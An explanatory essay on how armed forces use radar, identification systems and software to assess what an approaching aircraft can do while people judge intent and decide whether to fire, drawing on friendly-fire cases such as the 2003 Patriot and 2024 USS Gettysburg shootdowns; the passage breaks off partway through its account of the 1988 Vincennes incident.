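# Human judgement of intent to use force where machines assess capability

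## What capability, hostile intent and the decision to use force mean

Armed forces that detect something coming towards them need to work out what it can do and whether the people controlling it mean to attack, then decide whether to use force against it. Machines have long helped assess capability. Radar, satellites and classification software help establish what an aircraft is, how fast it flies and what it can carry. Newer software also offers advice on intent and targets, and soldiers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how far to rely on it.

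Suppose a warship's radar shows an armed aircraft flying towards the ship. The crew recognise the type and know that its missiles can reach them. They have assessed its capability, which is what a weapon, aircraft or force can do, whether or not anyone means to use it. They do not yet know why the pilot is approaching. The pilot may be patrolling, testing the ship's reactions, lost, or waiting for an order. Hostile intent is another party's purpose to attack, and the crew can only infer it from what they observe. A captain who is fairly sure of that purpose must still choose whether to fire, warn the aircraft, turn away or wait. This choice is the decision to use force, and the captain makes it under rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom forces may use force. If the aircraft has already launched a missile, the crew face a hostile act, which is an attack that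 has begun, and they have much less need to infer the pilot's intent.

A case from 3 February 2026 comes close to this, except that the aircraft had no pilot aboard. The defence news site TWZ reported in *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone* that an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone flying towards the fighter's aircraft carrier in the Arabian Sea, about 500 miles from Iran's coast. US Central Command identified the drone as a Shahed-139, a type that may be able to carry small munitions. A spokesman said it had approached "with unclear intent" and kept coming despite American efforts to de-escalate, and called the shooting self-defence. The Iranian news outlet Tasnim gave the type as a Shahed-129 and said the drone was on a lawful reconnaissance flight. A drone can fly the same path to photograph a carrier as to bomb it, so the radar track could not show this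 drone's purpose, and the Americans fired without claiming to know it.

Because nobody was on board the drone, they also had a reason to fire that was unrelated to its purpose. Drones carry a lower risk of escalation for that reason, as TWZ noted, and this affects both the decision to fly them provocatively and the decision to shoot them down. If two aviators had been in the cockpit, the same evidence of intent might well have led to a different decision.

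### Singer's formula

Analysts often combine capability and intent in a formula that the political scientist J. David Singer published in 1958, in a paper on Cold War armament:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Every term in Singer's formula concerns what an observer believes. Singer was describing how a government comes to feel threatened, and that feeling can differ a good deal from the danger it is in. He presented the formula in a discussion of disarmament. Greenhough explains in *The origin of threat assessment* that its lesson was that removing either factor would remove the perceived threat. The idea was older, though Singer put it in a form that people could remember. In *Rethinking Threat*, Vandepeer (2011) found that British and American agencies sorted their assessments of the Soviet Union under "intentions" and "capabilities" in the late 1940s, and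 that a 1936 book on combat intelligence had already weighed one against the other.

Some invented figures, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how it works. The last column adds the two estimates instead of multiplying them.

| Other party | Capability | Intent | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ally | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.92 |
| Weak enemy | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| Strong rival | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 1.30 |

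Multiplying capability by intent gives both the ally and the weak enemy scores near zero, which matches common sense, since few governments worry about a friend's bombers or a hostile neighbour with no army. Adding them gives each about 70 per cent of the rival's total, which is far too high. Some people still write the formula with a plus sign. Vandepeer quotes a 2001 US Army War College publication that gives the "traditional measure" as capability plus intent, though its author probably meant only that a threat needs both.

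Multiplying capability by intent makes sense only if both scales have a true zero and even steps, so that an intent of 0.4 is twice an intent of 0.2, and nobody has a unit for intent. On Vandepeer's account, agencies used the two factors as headings and did not actually multiply them. The arithmetic still shows how much of the uncertainty comes from intent. Suppose analysts know a rival's capability to within 10%, between 0.72 and 0.88, but can place its intent only between 0.1 and 0.6. The product then ranges from about 0.07 to 0.53. If they had perfect sensors and knew capability was exactly 0.80, the product would still range from 0.08 to 0.48, a sixfold difference.

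The intelligence scholar Richard Betts wrote that if either capability or intent is zero, so is the threat. This holds when the value really is zero, but analysts usually have only a lack of evidence. Vandepeer gives the example of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, before which agencies had identified no sign of an intent to attack. If an analyst treats "no sign of intent" as zero, the threat comes out as zero however large the capability. Accidents are an exception to the rule, because they can be dangerous without any hostile intent. In 1962 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's central intelligence assessments, warned that a mechanical or electrical fault might launch a nuclear missile.

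The formula also treats its two factors as independent. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, objected that theorists had modelled arms levels in one set of equations and friendship or hostility between nations in another, when common sense suggests that each affects the other. A country that sees its neighbour buying missiles may decide the neighbour is hostile and arm itself in turn. Multiplying the two factors then counts the missiles twice, once as capability and again as evidence of intent. A forecasting model at the University of Denver instead starts from an observed level of threat and adjusts it by one term for power and another for everything else.

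Other critics doubt that the formula directs analysts to the right evidence. Glen Segell, whose work Vandepeer reviews, argued that it suits states but misses upheavals below the level of the state, such as the French Revolution or the coups that followed decolonisation. In those cases, analysts had no state military build-up to measure and no chain of command whose plans they could read. Segell thought agencies kept the method because it is simple to teach and survives staff turnover. Cynthia Kurtz and David Snowden, who study decision-making, questioned the assumption that states always act deliberately. They wanted analysts to ask what an event means before asking what someone intended. The private intelligence firm Stratfor similarly complained that the CIA had studied Mikhail Gorbachev's intentions while forces outside any Soviet leader's control brought down the Soviet Union.

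Of these objections, the one about deliberate action matters most to a ship's crew, because an aircraft may be off course or have a broken radio. Segell's objection applies most strongly to assessments of terrorist groups, which are Vandepeer's main concern. Analysts tend to infer both the intent and the capability of these groups from their last attack. Australia's security service wrote in 2003 that al-Qaeda retained "the intent and capability" for terrorism, and cited recent bombings as evidence. But a suicide attack kills the attackers and puts guards on alert, so the group may be weaker afterwards.

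The formula is still a useful reminder that a count of weapons is only half an assessment. But it does not produce a number anyone should act on, and it has no term for the captain's choice. A high score is not enough reason to fire, because it leaves out who else might be hit, what a warning might achieve and what the other side would do next.

### Why intent is harder to observe than capability

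Military hardware lasts and can be observed, while a decision to attack leaves far less evidence. A warship takes years to build and a satellite can photograph it in harbour. A count of aircraft made on Monday is still roughly right on Friday. But a few people can decide to attack overnight, hide the decision behind friendly statements and drop it the next morning. If they have not yet decided, even a perfect spy would find no decision to report.

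Planners sometimes forget the difference between capability and intent. In its 1971 strategic assessment, the Australian government judged an Indonesian attack very unlikely and expected "warning over a period of years" of any change in Indonesia's intention or capability. Building an invasion fleet could reasonably take years, but it is hard to see why a change of intention should take as long.

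Matthew Perl, whose research Vandepeer cites, found that American and British assessments in the early Cold War agreed about Soviet capabilities but differed about Soviet intentions. The Americans deduced intentions from communist ideology, while the British looked at several factors, including what the Soviet Union had done. The two allies exchanged intelligence, which may explain some of their agreement on capabilities, but they still disagreed about intentions, even with access to much of the same material.

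Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, remembered the period differently. He thought Soviet intentions were clear, which left analysts free to concentrate on capabilities. The two accounts may concern different kinds of intent. A state's general hostility can be obvious for decades while its plan to attack on a given day stays unknown, and a crew or government deciding whether to fire needs to know about the plan. Long-range purposes are no easier to establish. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo quotes an American ambassador who saw "a question mark" over China's intentions, and Chinese officials who suspected that American policy was a ploy to hold back China's growth. Each government could establish far more easily that the other had a navy.

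Capability is easier to establish than intent, but it can still be difficult. States hide weapons and bluff about ones they lack. The four men who attacked London's transport system in 2005 used home-made bombs, which no count of military equipment would have included. Correctly identifying a drone as a type that can carry munitions does not establish that it was carrying any.

### Decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

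Two kinds of military software bear on these judgements, and public debate tends to group them together as "AI". A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them from elaborate decision trees. Developers now train many of them on data. The paper describes their role using the American colonel John Boyd's division of decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the first two stages, the software sorts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation. It can then generate and rank options for the third. A current example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which displays the battlefield on a digital map. The US military uses it in all its regional commands, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield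 Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it may attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, even if it steers itself all the way to them.

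The "loop" phrases describe a person's role in a weapon's attacks. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only on a human command. Human Rights Watch defined the term this way in 2012, as *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human supervision. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis on the legal website Just Security, matches "in" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

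The same machine can move between these positions. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone finds a possible target, an operator must make the final decision, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security reasonably concludes that autonomy depends on what a force allows a weapon to do as well as on what its engineers have built.

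Phrases such as "in the loop" don't specify how much the person knows. A gunner who has watched a vehicle for an hour is in the loop, and so is an officer who approves the fortieth entry on a list compiled by software. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons, so software that only compiles the list has largely fallen outside it. The House Armed Services Committee proposed extending the directive to mission planning in its version of the 2027 defence bill. One analyst called that a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

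### The chain from detection to strike

Soldiers call the sequence that ends in an attack the "kill chain", and Just Security gives the short version as identifying, tracking and engaging a target. That version has no separate place for intent or for the decision. The omission does little harm in open war, where forces may generally attack an enemy tank whatever its crew is planning that afternoon. It matters a great deal when an unknown aircraft approaches a ship in peacetime. A fuller chain for that case runs as follows:

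1. **Detection.** A sensor picks up a radar echo, a heat source or a radio signal.
2. **Tracking.** Software joins successive readings into a path, with a speed, height and heading.
3. **Identification.** The crew and their equipment establish what the object is and whose side it is on.
4. **Capability.** From the type, and from whatever they can learn of its load, they work out what it could do and from what distance.
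5. **Hostile intent.** They judge whether the people controlling it mean to attack, using its behaviour, its response to warnings and the wider situation.
6. **Decision to use force.** A person with the authority to do so chooses to fire or to hold fire, under the rules of engagement.
7. **Engagement.** The weapon attacks, and the crew check what it hit.

In practice the steps overlap, and crews repeat them as new readings arrive. A mistake at one step leads to mistakes at later ones. A crew that takes an airliner for a fighter at the third step will misjudge the aircraft's capability at the fourth, and will probably interpret an ordinary descent as hostile at the fifth.

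A decision-support system can work on everything up to the fifth step and then give a recommendation to the person at the sixth. An autonomous weapon changes the order, because its commanders decide before it has detected anything. They set which sensor readings it will treat as a target, where it may search and for how long. Governments face a slower version of the same chain when they watch a neighbour's army. Satellite images can show how many tanks are at the border, but somebody still has to judge whether the neighbour means to send them across, and then decide whether to strike first, mobilise or wait.

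## How machines establish what an aircraft or weapon is and can do

The equipment on a warship or in a missile battery often has only a minute or two to combine different kinds of evidence and label a radar echo as, for example, a "friendly fighter" or an "incoming missile". Mistakes in this process led American crews to shoot down aircraft from their own side in 2003 and 2024.

### From an echo to a moving track

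A radar transmits pulses of radio waves and detects their echoes. The delay gives the distance. Radio waves travel 300,000 km a second, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second has come from an object 150 km away. At this point the crew know only that something is there. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so the same aircraft at twice the range returns a sixteenth of the energy. Engineers have to choose how faint an echo the radar should report. A low threshold clutters the screen with sea waves, rain and birds, while a high one makes the radar miss small drones. The curve of the Earth also hides anything flying low until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile at a height of 5 metres only within about 28 km, and a missile travelling at 280 metres a second covers that distance in about 100 seconds.

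Tracking software joins the echoes from successive radar sweeps into a track, which shows the crew an object's path and heading. It predicts where the object will be next and adds the echo nearest that point to the track. When two aircraft cross or fly close together, the software may add one aircraft's echo to the other's track, and any label the crew gave the first aircraft then follows the second. Two radars following the same aircraft can also produce two tracks, so that one aircraft appears to the crew as two.

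A radar calculates an aircraft's speed from its change in position or from the Doppler shift, the small change in an echo's frequency when the aircraft moves towards or away from the radar. An aircraft flying across the beam produces almost no shift. The radar calculates height from the distance and the angle of the beam, and an error of half a degree at 100 km puts the aircraft nearly 900 metres too high or too low. Crews can also misread a correct figure, as some of the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes did before it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

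Speed and height are more useful for ruling out what an object might be than for confirming what it is. An object flying at 1,500 metres a second cannot be an airliner, but one flying at 250 could be any of many kinds of aircraft. A jet descending towards its base can also follow much the same path as a missile diving at a nearby battery.

### Identification friend or foe

A ship or ground station can check whose side an aircraft is on by sending it a radio signal, which a transponder on board answers automatically with a code. This is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes five modes, which can work together or alone. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. Mode 4 is encrypted, so it is much harder for an enemy to fake.

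A valid Mode 4 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A crew can infer much less from silence, because IFF has no reply that means "foe" and a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder is as silent as an enemy one. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* noted that a pilot who switched the transponder off by accident could cause a friendly-fire incident. The crew may also get no valid reply because the ship's receiver is broken or nobody has loaded the current codes.

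### Emissions and stored signatures

An aircraft's radar transmissions can help identify it. A receiver can measure the frequency and timing of the pulses, and software can compare them with a library of known radars. A match suggests a type of aircraft, sometimes before the receiving crew's own radar has detected it. The method fails when the pilot turns the radar off, and it can mislead when two countries have bought the same radar.

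The radar echo also carries clues, because spinning engine blades leave a pattern in it that differs between engine types. In *Cutting the Cord* (2014), Rob Trsek, a US Air Force pilot, describes the infrared seeker of the AIM-9X air-to-air missile, which compares the image of its target with stored images to identify the type of aircraft. Any such comparison depends on the library of stored examples. An aircraft missing from the library may be misidentified as the most similar one in it, and external fuel tanks or an unusual viewing angle can prevent a correct match for an aircraft that is included.

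Commanders could require a minimum degree of match before a weapon fires. Trsek suggests setting this threshold separately for each kind of target, and acknowledges that a high threshold will sometimes make the mission fail. The same trade-off applies to the target profile of an autonomous weapon.

Fighter pilots already depend heavily on this kind of evidence. They can fire at an enemy 20 or 30 miles away, long before they can see it. A controller may have labelled the target hostile based on its point of origin, height, speed, heading, emissions and lack of a friendly reply. "Hostile" on a screen usually means that the object belongs to the enemy, and doesn't show what its pilot plans to do. Trsek thinks it is absurd to blame a fighter pilot for an error in data that no one could have checked with their own senses.

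Eyesight is not a dependable check either. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew close enough to look at a pair of helicopters over northern Iraq, took them for Soviet-made Hinds, and shot them down. The helicopters were American Black Hawks, and all 26 people aboard died. Their IFF settings were wrong. The crew of an American radar plane knew the Black Hawks were in the area and did not tell the fighter pilots.

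### Weapon range and time to impact

Once the crew have an aircraft's type, they can look up which weapons it can carry and their range. Suppose an aircraft is 90 km away and closing at 250 metres a second. It will be overhead in six minutes, but if its type can carry a missile with a range of 60 km, it could launch after flying another 30 km, which leaves the crew two minutes. This estimate holds only if the type is right and the aircraft is carrying the missile, and it changes if the aircraft turns.

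Ballistic missiles are easier to assess because gravity and air resistance determine most of their path after the motor burns out, so software can calculate where they will land. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces used such a prediction to save ammunition. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a Central Command spokesperson who said that American forces did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

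### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate system can be wrong about most of the objects it flags as hostile if few of the objects it tracks are hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that a system follows 1,000 tracks, of which 5 are hostile, and that it flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 2% of the rest. It would flag about 25 tracks, and about 20 of them would not be hostile.

- Hostile tracks flagged: 0.95 × 5 = 4.75
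- Other tracks flagged: 0.02 × 995 = 19.9
- Share of flagged tracks that are hostile: 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 19.9) = about 19%

Roughly four out of five alarms are false, although the system misjudges only about one track in fifty. The same equipment does far better when enemies are common:

| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | Hostile tracks flagged | Other tracks flagged | Share of flagged tracks that are hostile |
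|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 19.9 | 19% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 19.0 | 71% |
| 200 | 190 | 16.0 | 92% |
| 500 | 475 | 10.0 | 98% |

A manufacturer who tests a system with equal numbers of friendly and enemy aircraft will get the result in the bottom row, and a crew trained in exercises full of incoming missiles may come to expect it. Enemy objects were far rarer in the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights against nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, about one in 85 of the example system's alarms would be correct. For 95% of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one friendly object in 80,000.

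A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If the 24.65 flagged tracks in the original example go through another such test with the same error rates, about 92% of those flagged again are hostile. But the gain disappears if both tests are wrong for the same reason. For example, a crew learns nothing new by asking for an IFF reply if the software has already counted the missing reply against the aircraft.

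### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based missile system. Its computers sort incoming objects by type, predict where missiles will land and, as MIT Technology Review describes, show the results to operators as icons on a screen. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

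At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The crew requested an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and got none. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

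The software had applied its classification rule correctly. It used the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, and the Tornado met every criterion. But the rule was too broad because its programmers had based it on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The British inquiry thought they should have based it on what Iraq was known to have. The Ministry of Defence also criticised the rules of engagement for doing too little to stop a crew from firing at a mislabelled friendly aircraft.

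Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF before the engines started and found it working. The inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission, and concluded that its power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying home without IFF. The Patriot battery could not try Mode 1 as well because it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its only contact with headquarters was through a radio relay with another battery.

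So the operators had to make the final decision with very little to base it on. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats more than Iraqi ones and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that they had complied with the rules.

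A few days later, in April, Patriot missiles also destroyed an American jet and killed its pilot, which brought the deaths from the two shootdowns to three. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Agreement between three sets of operators is much weaker confirmation if they were using similar software and had the same training, since they could then all make the same mistake.

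The Defense Science Board blamed several problems. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Patriot batteries, radar planes and the Navy's Aegis warships did not reliably share or match up their tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The board also thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control and new software, displays and training.

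More control would have given the crew that shot down the Tornado one useful option, which was to wait. The British inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting is risky for a crew who believe a missile is heading for their own radar, and it would have been the wrong choice if the missile had been real. The crew therefore needed better information at least as much as more control.

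Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the Los Angeles Times that there was never any reason to fire at an aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was not flying. His point about base rates is hard to fault, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down thought they were firing at a missile.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

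Twenty-one years later, the crew of an American warship made a similar mistake while facing a much more experienced enemy. The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On 21 December 2024 the group launched its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Early the next morning, local time, as jets were returning to the carrier, the crew fired a missile at an F/A-18 that they had mistaken for a Houthi cruise missile.

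The two aviators watched the missile climb, thought it was meant for a drone, and then saw it turn towards them. They ejected before it hit, and both survived. About a minute later the ship fired at a second F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

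The Navy's investigation, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* covers most fully, found trouble at nearly every stage of identification. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead had problems with its radar. The IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks, sometimes showing stale information or failing to match replies to the tracks that ships in the group shared. Link 16, the data network that ships and jets use to report their positions, had also been dropping out, and Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours that evening.

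In 2003 the aircraft's transponder had probably failed, but this time the main fault was on the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning, and that nobody had told them about the IFF malfunction. They believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

That belief did a lot of damage. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy vessels more than 200 times since October 2023, so the crew had reason to expect a missile. But when a carrier is recovering its aircraft, many of the objects approaching it will be friendly jets. By assuming that these had all landed, the crew put themselves at the bottom of the base-rate table when they were probably much nearer the top.

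The crew was also slow to correct the mistake. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. In its own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy emphasised people more than equipment, blaming too little joint training, a crew who did not challenge one another forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the carrier.

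The investigators held the ship's captain responsible despite the faulty equipment. They judged the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and the Navy removed him from command in January 2025. That seems partly fair, since a captain who knew how unreliable the IFF was should have given little weight to a missing reply. But a senior officer told TWZ that the IFF problem had appeared across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis. Part of the problem was known by 2005, when the Defense Science Board named Aegis as one of the systems that did not share tracks properly.

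More such losses have occurred in 2026, during the American war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March, and all six crew members survived. The military said at the time that it was investigating the cause, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, gives only that initial account. On 4 December an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary statement quoted in Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). Without fuller findings, nobody outside the investigations can say whether IFF, a bad track or a hasty decision was to blame.

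### What a correct label leaves open

A correct label would have saved the Tornado and both F/A-18s, because no crew wants to shoot down its own side's aircraft. It is much less help in deciding whether to fire when the aircraft belongs to a country that the crew's own is not at war with. When an Iranian drone flew towards the USS Abraham Lincoln in February 2026, even a clean track and a correct label would not have shown the crew why it was coming.

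## How people judge that someone is about to attack

Rules of engagement tell a crew what kind of behaviour justifies firing when a correct label is not enough to decide. *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* (Carswell, 2014) describes how commanders and their lawyers draft these rules and then reduce them to a pocket card for each soldier, so a few short phrases have to cover many situations.

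### Hostile act and hostile intent in the rules

The American standing rules, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, give commanders a permanent right and duty to defend their units against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent". Much of the document is secret, but *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, gives the main definitions:

- A hostile act is "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has chosen to protect. It includes force that directly obstructs the forces' mission.
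- Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of these. It includes a threat of force to obstruct the mission.
- Whether force is imminent depends on everything the American forces know at the time. The word "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

Commanders at any level can make this judgement. They should try to calm the situation if they have time, but the rules don't require it. Once the government has declared a force hostile, American units may attack its members for belonging to it, without any evidence of intent. But where the enemy dresses like civilians, soldiers often cannot tell who belongs to it and still have to judge intent.

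The American definition does not mention capability, but the Sanremo Handbook requires an identifiable threat that shows both capability and intention. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) published the handbook in 2009 as a model for any country. People often attribute this two-part test to NATO, which does not publish its rules in full. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) quotes NATO's definition of hostile intent only as an "intention to inflict damage". NATO's examples include moving within weapons range and using ships to shadow a force.

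The American document itself contains a similar test, in its rules for troops working inside the United States. Under those rules, a person may count as an imminent threat if they can kill or seriously injure someone and show that they intend to. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) points out that the rules for operations abroad omit this test without explanation. The clinic thinks adding it would make soldiers' judgements less subjective. It would probably help a little, since soldiers would at least have to consider capability and intention separately. But intention is harder to judge, and the test doesn't specify what counts as evidence of it.

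### European rules and the dispute over "imminent"

France, Germany and Britain base a soldier's right of self-defence on their own criminal law, which makes it much narrower than the American version. Their soldiers may respond to an attack that is under way or about to begin, often only as a last resort. They need a separate authorisation, covering hostile acts and hostile intent, to fire at a less direct threat such as someone laying a mine. These countries treat such fire as offensive force, so commanders and governments can withhold the authorisation. Germany withheld it in Afghanistan until 2009, as did Britain for most of the period after July 2007.

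Before the French parliament changed the law in 2005, a French soldier who obeyed an order to fire in response to hostile intent could in theory have faced a murder charge at home. In Kosovo, French troops facing a violent and partly armed mob could not use force in self-defence because they could not pick out an individual attacker.

Gaston put the same five situations to soldiers and military lawyers from the four armies. The answers to four of them show how far apart the armies were:

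| Situation | United States | France | Germany, after mid-2009 | Britain, mostly after 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing before the other side does | Yes | Most said no | Yes | Generally no |
| A man who has fired and then dropped his weapon | Yes | No | About half said yes | No |
| Someone who seems to be burying a bomb | Yes, with some evidence | Only with specific permission | In theory, but rarely sure enough | Generally no |
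| An unarmed lookout who seems to be reporting troop movements | Yes, if an attack seems imminent | Only with specific permission | No | No |

Much of the disagreement is over the word "imminent". NATO's rules define it as "manifest, instant and overwhelming", according to the Harvard clinic. In 2005 the American rules added a sentence, absent from the four earlier versions, saying that an imminent threat need not be immediate. An Army lawyer told the clinic that, read literally, the American definition "almost goes to infinity". Major Eric Montalvo, a Marine lawyer, has linked the 2005 change to the Bush administration's wider doctrine on when a state may strike first.

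A German commander gave Gaston the example of soldiers who find a known bomb-maker at work in a remote area. The bomb could not reach any troops for several days. The commander thought the Americans would consider the bomb-maker a lawful target and the Germans would not.

There is a reasonable argument for the American reading. A military lawyer described men carrying what looked like weapons across the Afghan-Pakistani border at a known transfer point, with no American troops nearby. Some commanders would fire because they might never find those men again. On this view, the decision depends on when the last chance to stop an attack will pass, which may be long before the attack itself. But an attack that is far off is harder to predict, and soldiers with days to spare can often arrest someone or move out of the way. The American text sets no limit on how far off the attack can be.

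### How sure a crew should be before firing

None of these rules gives a probability. A simple calculation shows what would determine one. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching aircraft is attacking. Let *H* be the number of people who will die if the crew hold fire and it hits them, and *W* the number they will kill if they fire and are wrong. If they hold fire, they can expect *p* × *H* deaths. If they fire, they can expect (1 − *p*) × *W* wrongful deaths. Firing costs fewer lives when:

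(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *H*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

Suppose a hit would kill 40 sailors and the aircraft, if harmless, is an airliner with 300 people aboard. The threshold is 300 / 340, so the crew should fire only if they are at least about 88% sure of an attack. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that a shot always stops a real attack and gives no weight to the attacker's own life.

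In this calculation, capability sets *H* and evidence of intent changes *p*, although, as critics of Singer's formula pointed out, the two are not fully independent. If the aircraft carries nothing that could hurt the ship, *H* is zero and the threshold is 1, so the crew should never fire, however hostile the pilot may be. Identification sets *W*. If the crew are certain that the aircraft is a fighter with two people aboard, the threshold falls to 2 / 42, or about 0.05. If they allow a one-in-five chance that a harmless aircraft would turn out to be the airliner, *W* averages about 62 and the threshold rises to 0.61.

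The crew can also wait for more evidence. Suppose they put the probability of attack at 0.9, just above the threshold. Waiting another minute would give a real attacker a one-in-four chance of hitting them first.

| Choice | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Fire now | 30 |
| Hold fire throughout | 36 |
| Wait a minute, learn the truth and act on it | 9 |
| Wait a minute, learn nothing and then make the better choice | 36 |

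Waiting a minute is therefore very valuable if it brings a clear answer, but worse than firing at once if it doesn't. With these figures, the wait is justified if it has slightly more than a one-in-five chance of settling the question. It needs a better chance if the attacker is more likely to hit first, and in the last seconds of a missile's flight there may be no time for a useful wait.

The formula counts only lives, so it leaves out the loss of the ship and the chance that a wrongful shot will start a war. It gives a sailor and a passenger equal weight, although the sailor accepted some danger by joining the navy and the captain has a particular duty to protect the crew. Under the formula, a crew should also shoot down any drone that might conceivably be armed, because *W* is then zero. Nobody on a warship can measure *p* to two decimal places. The formula is useful mainly for showing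 which mistakes are dangerous, and the crew of the USS Vincennes made several of them at once.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, near the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats that had fired near its helicopter that morning. The captain, William Rogers, had intelligence that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian airliners also used. The account below draws mainly on the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Times are in Iranian time, and some are approximate.

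- **10:17.** Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's Aegis combat system detected it about 47 nautical miles away, and its transponder sent a civilian code.
- **10:18.** A sailor looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. The delay and the Gulf's several time zones made this an easy mistake.
- **10:19.** The ship began to broadcast warnings. Around this time the same sailor also saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had probably left his equipment pointing at the airport, where it picked up a different aircraft. Word spread through the control room that the approaching aircraft was an F-14.
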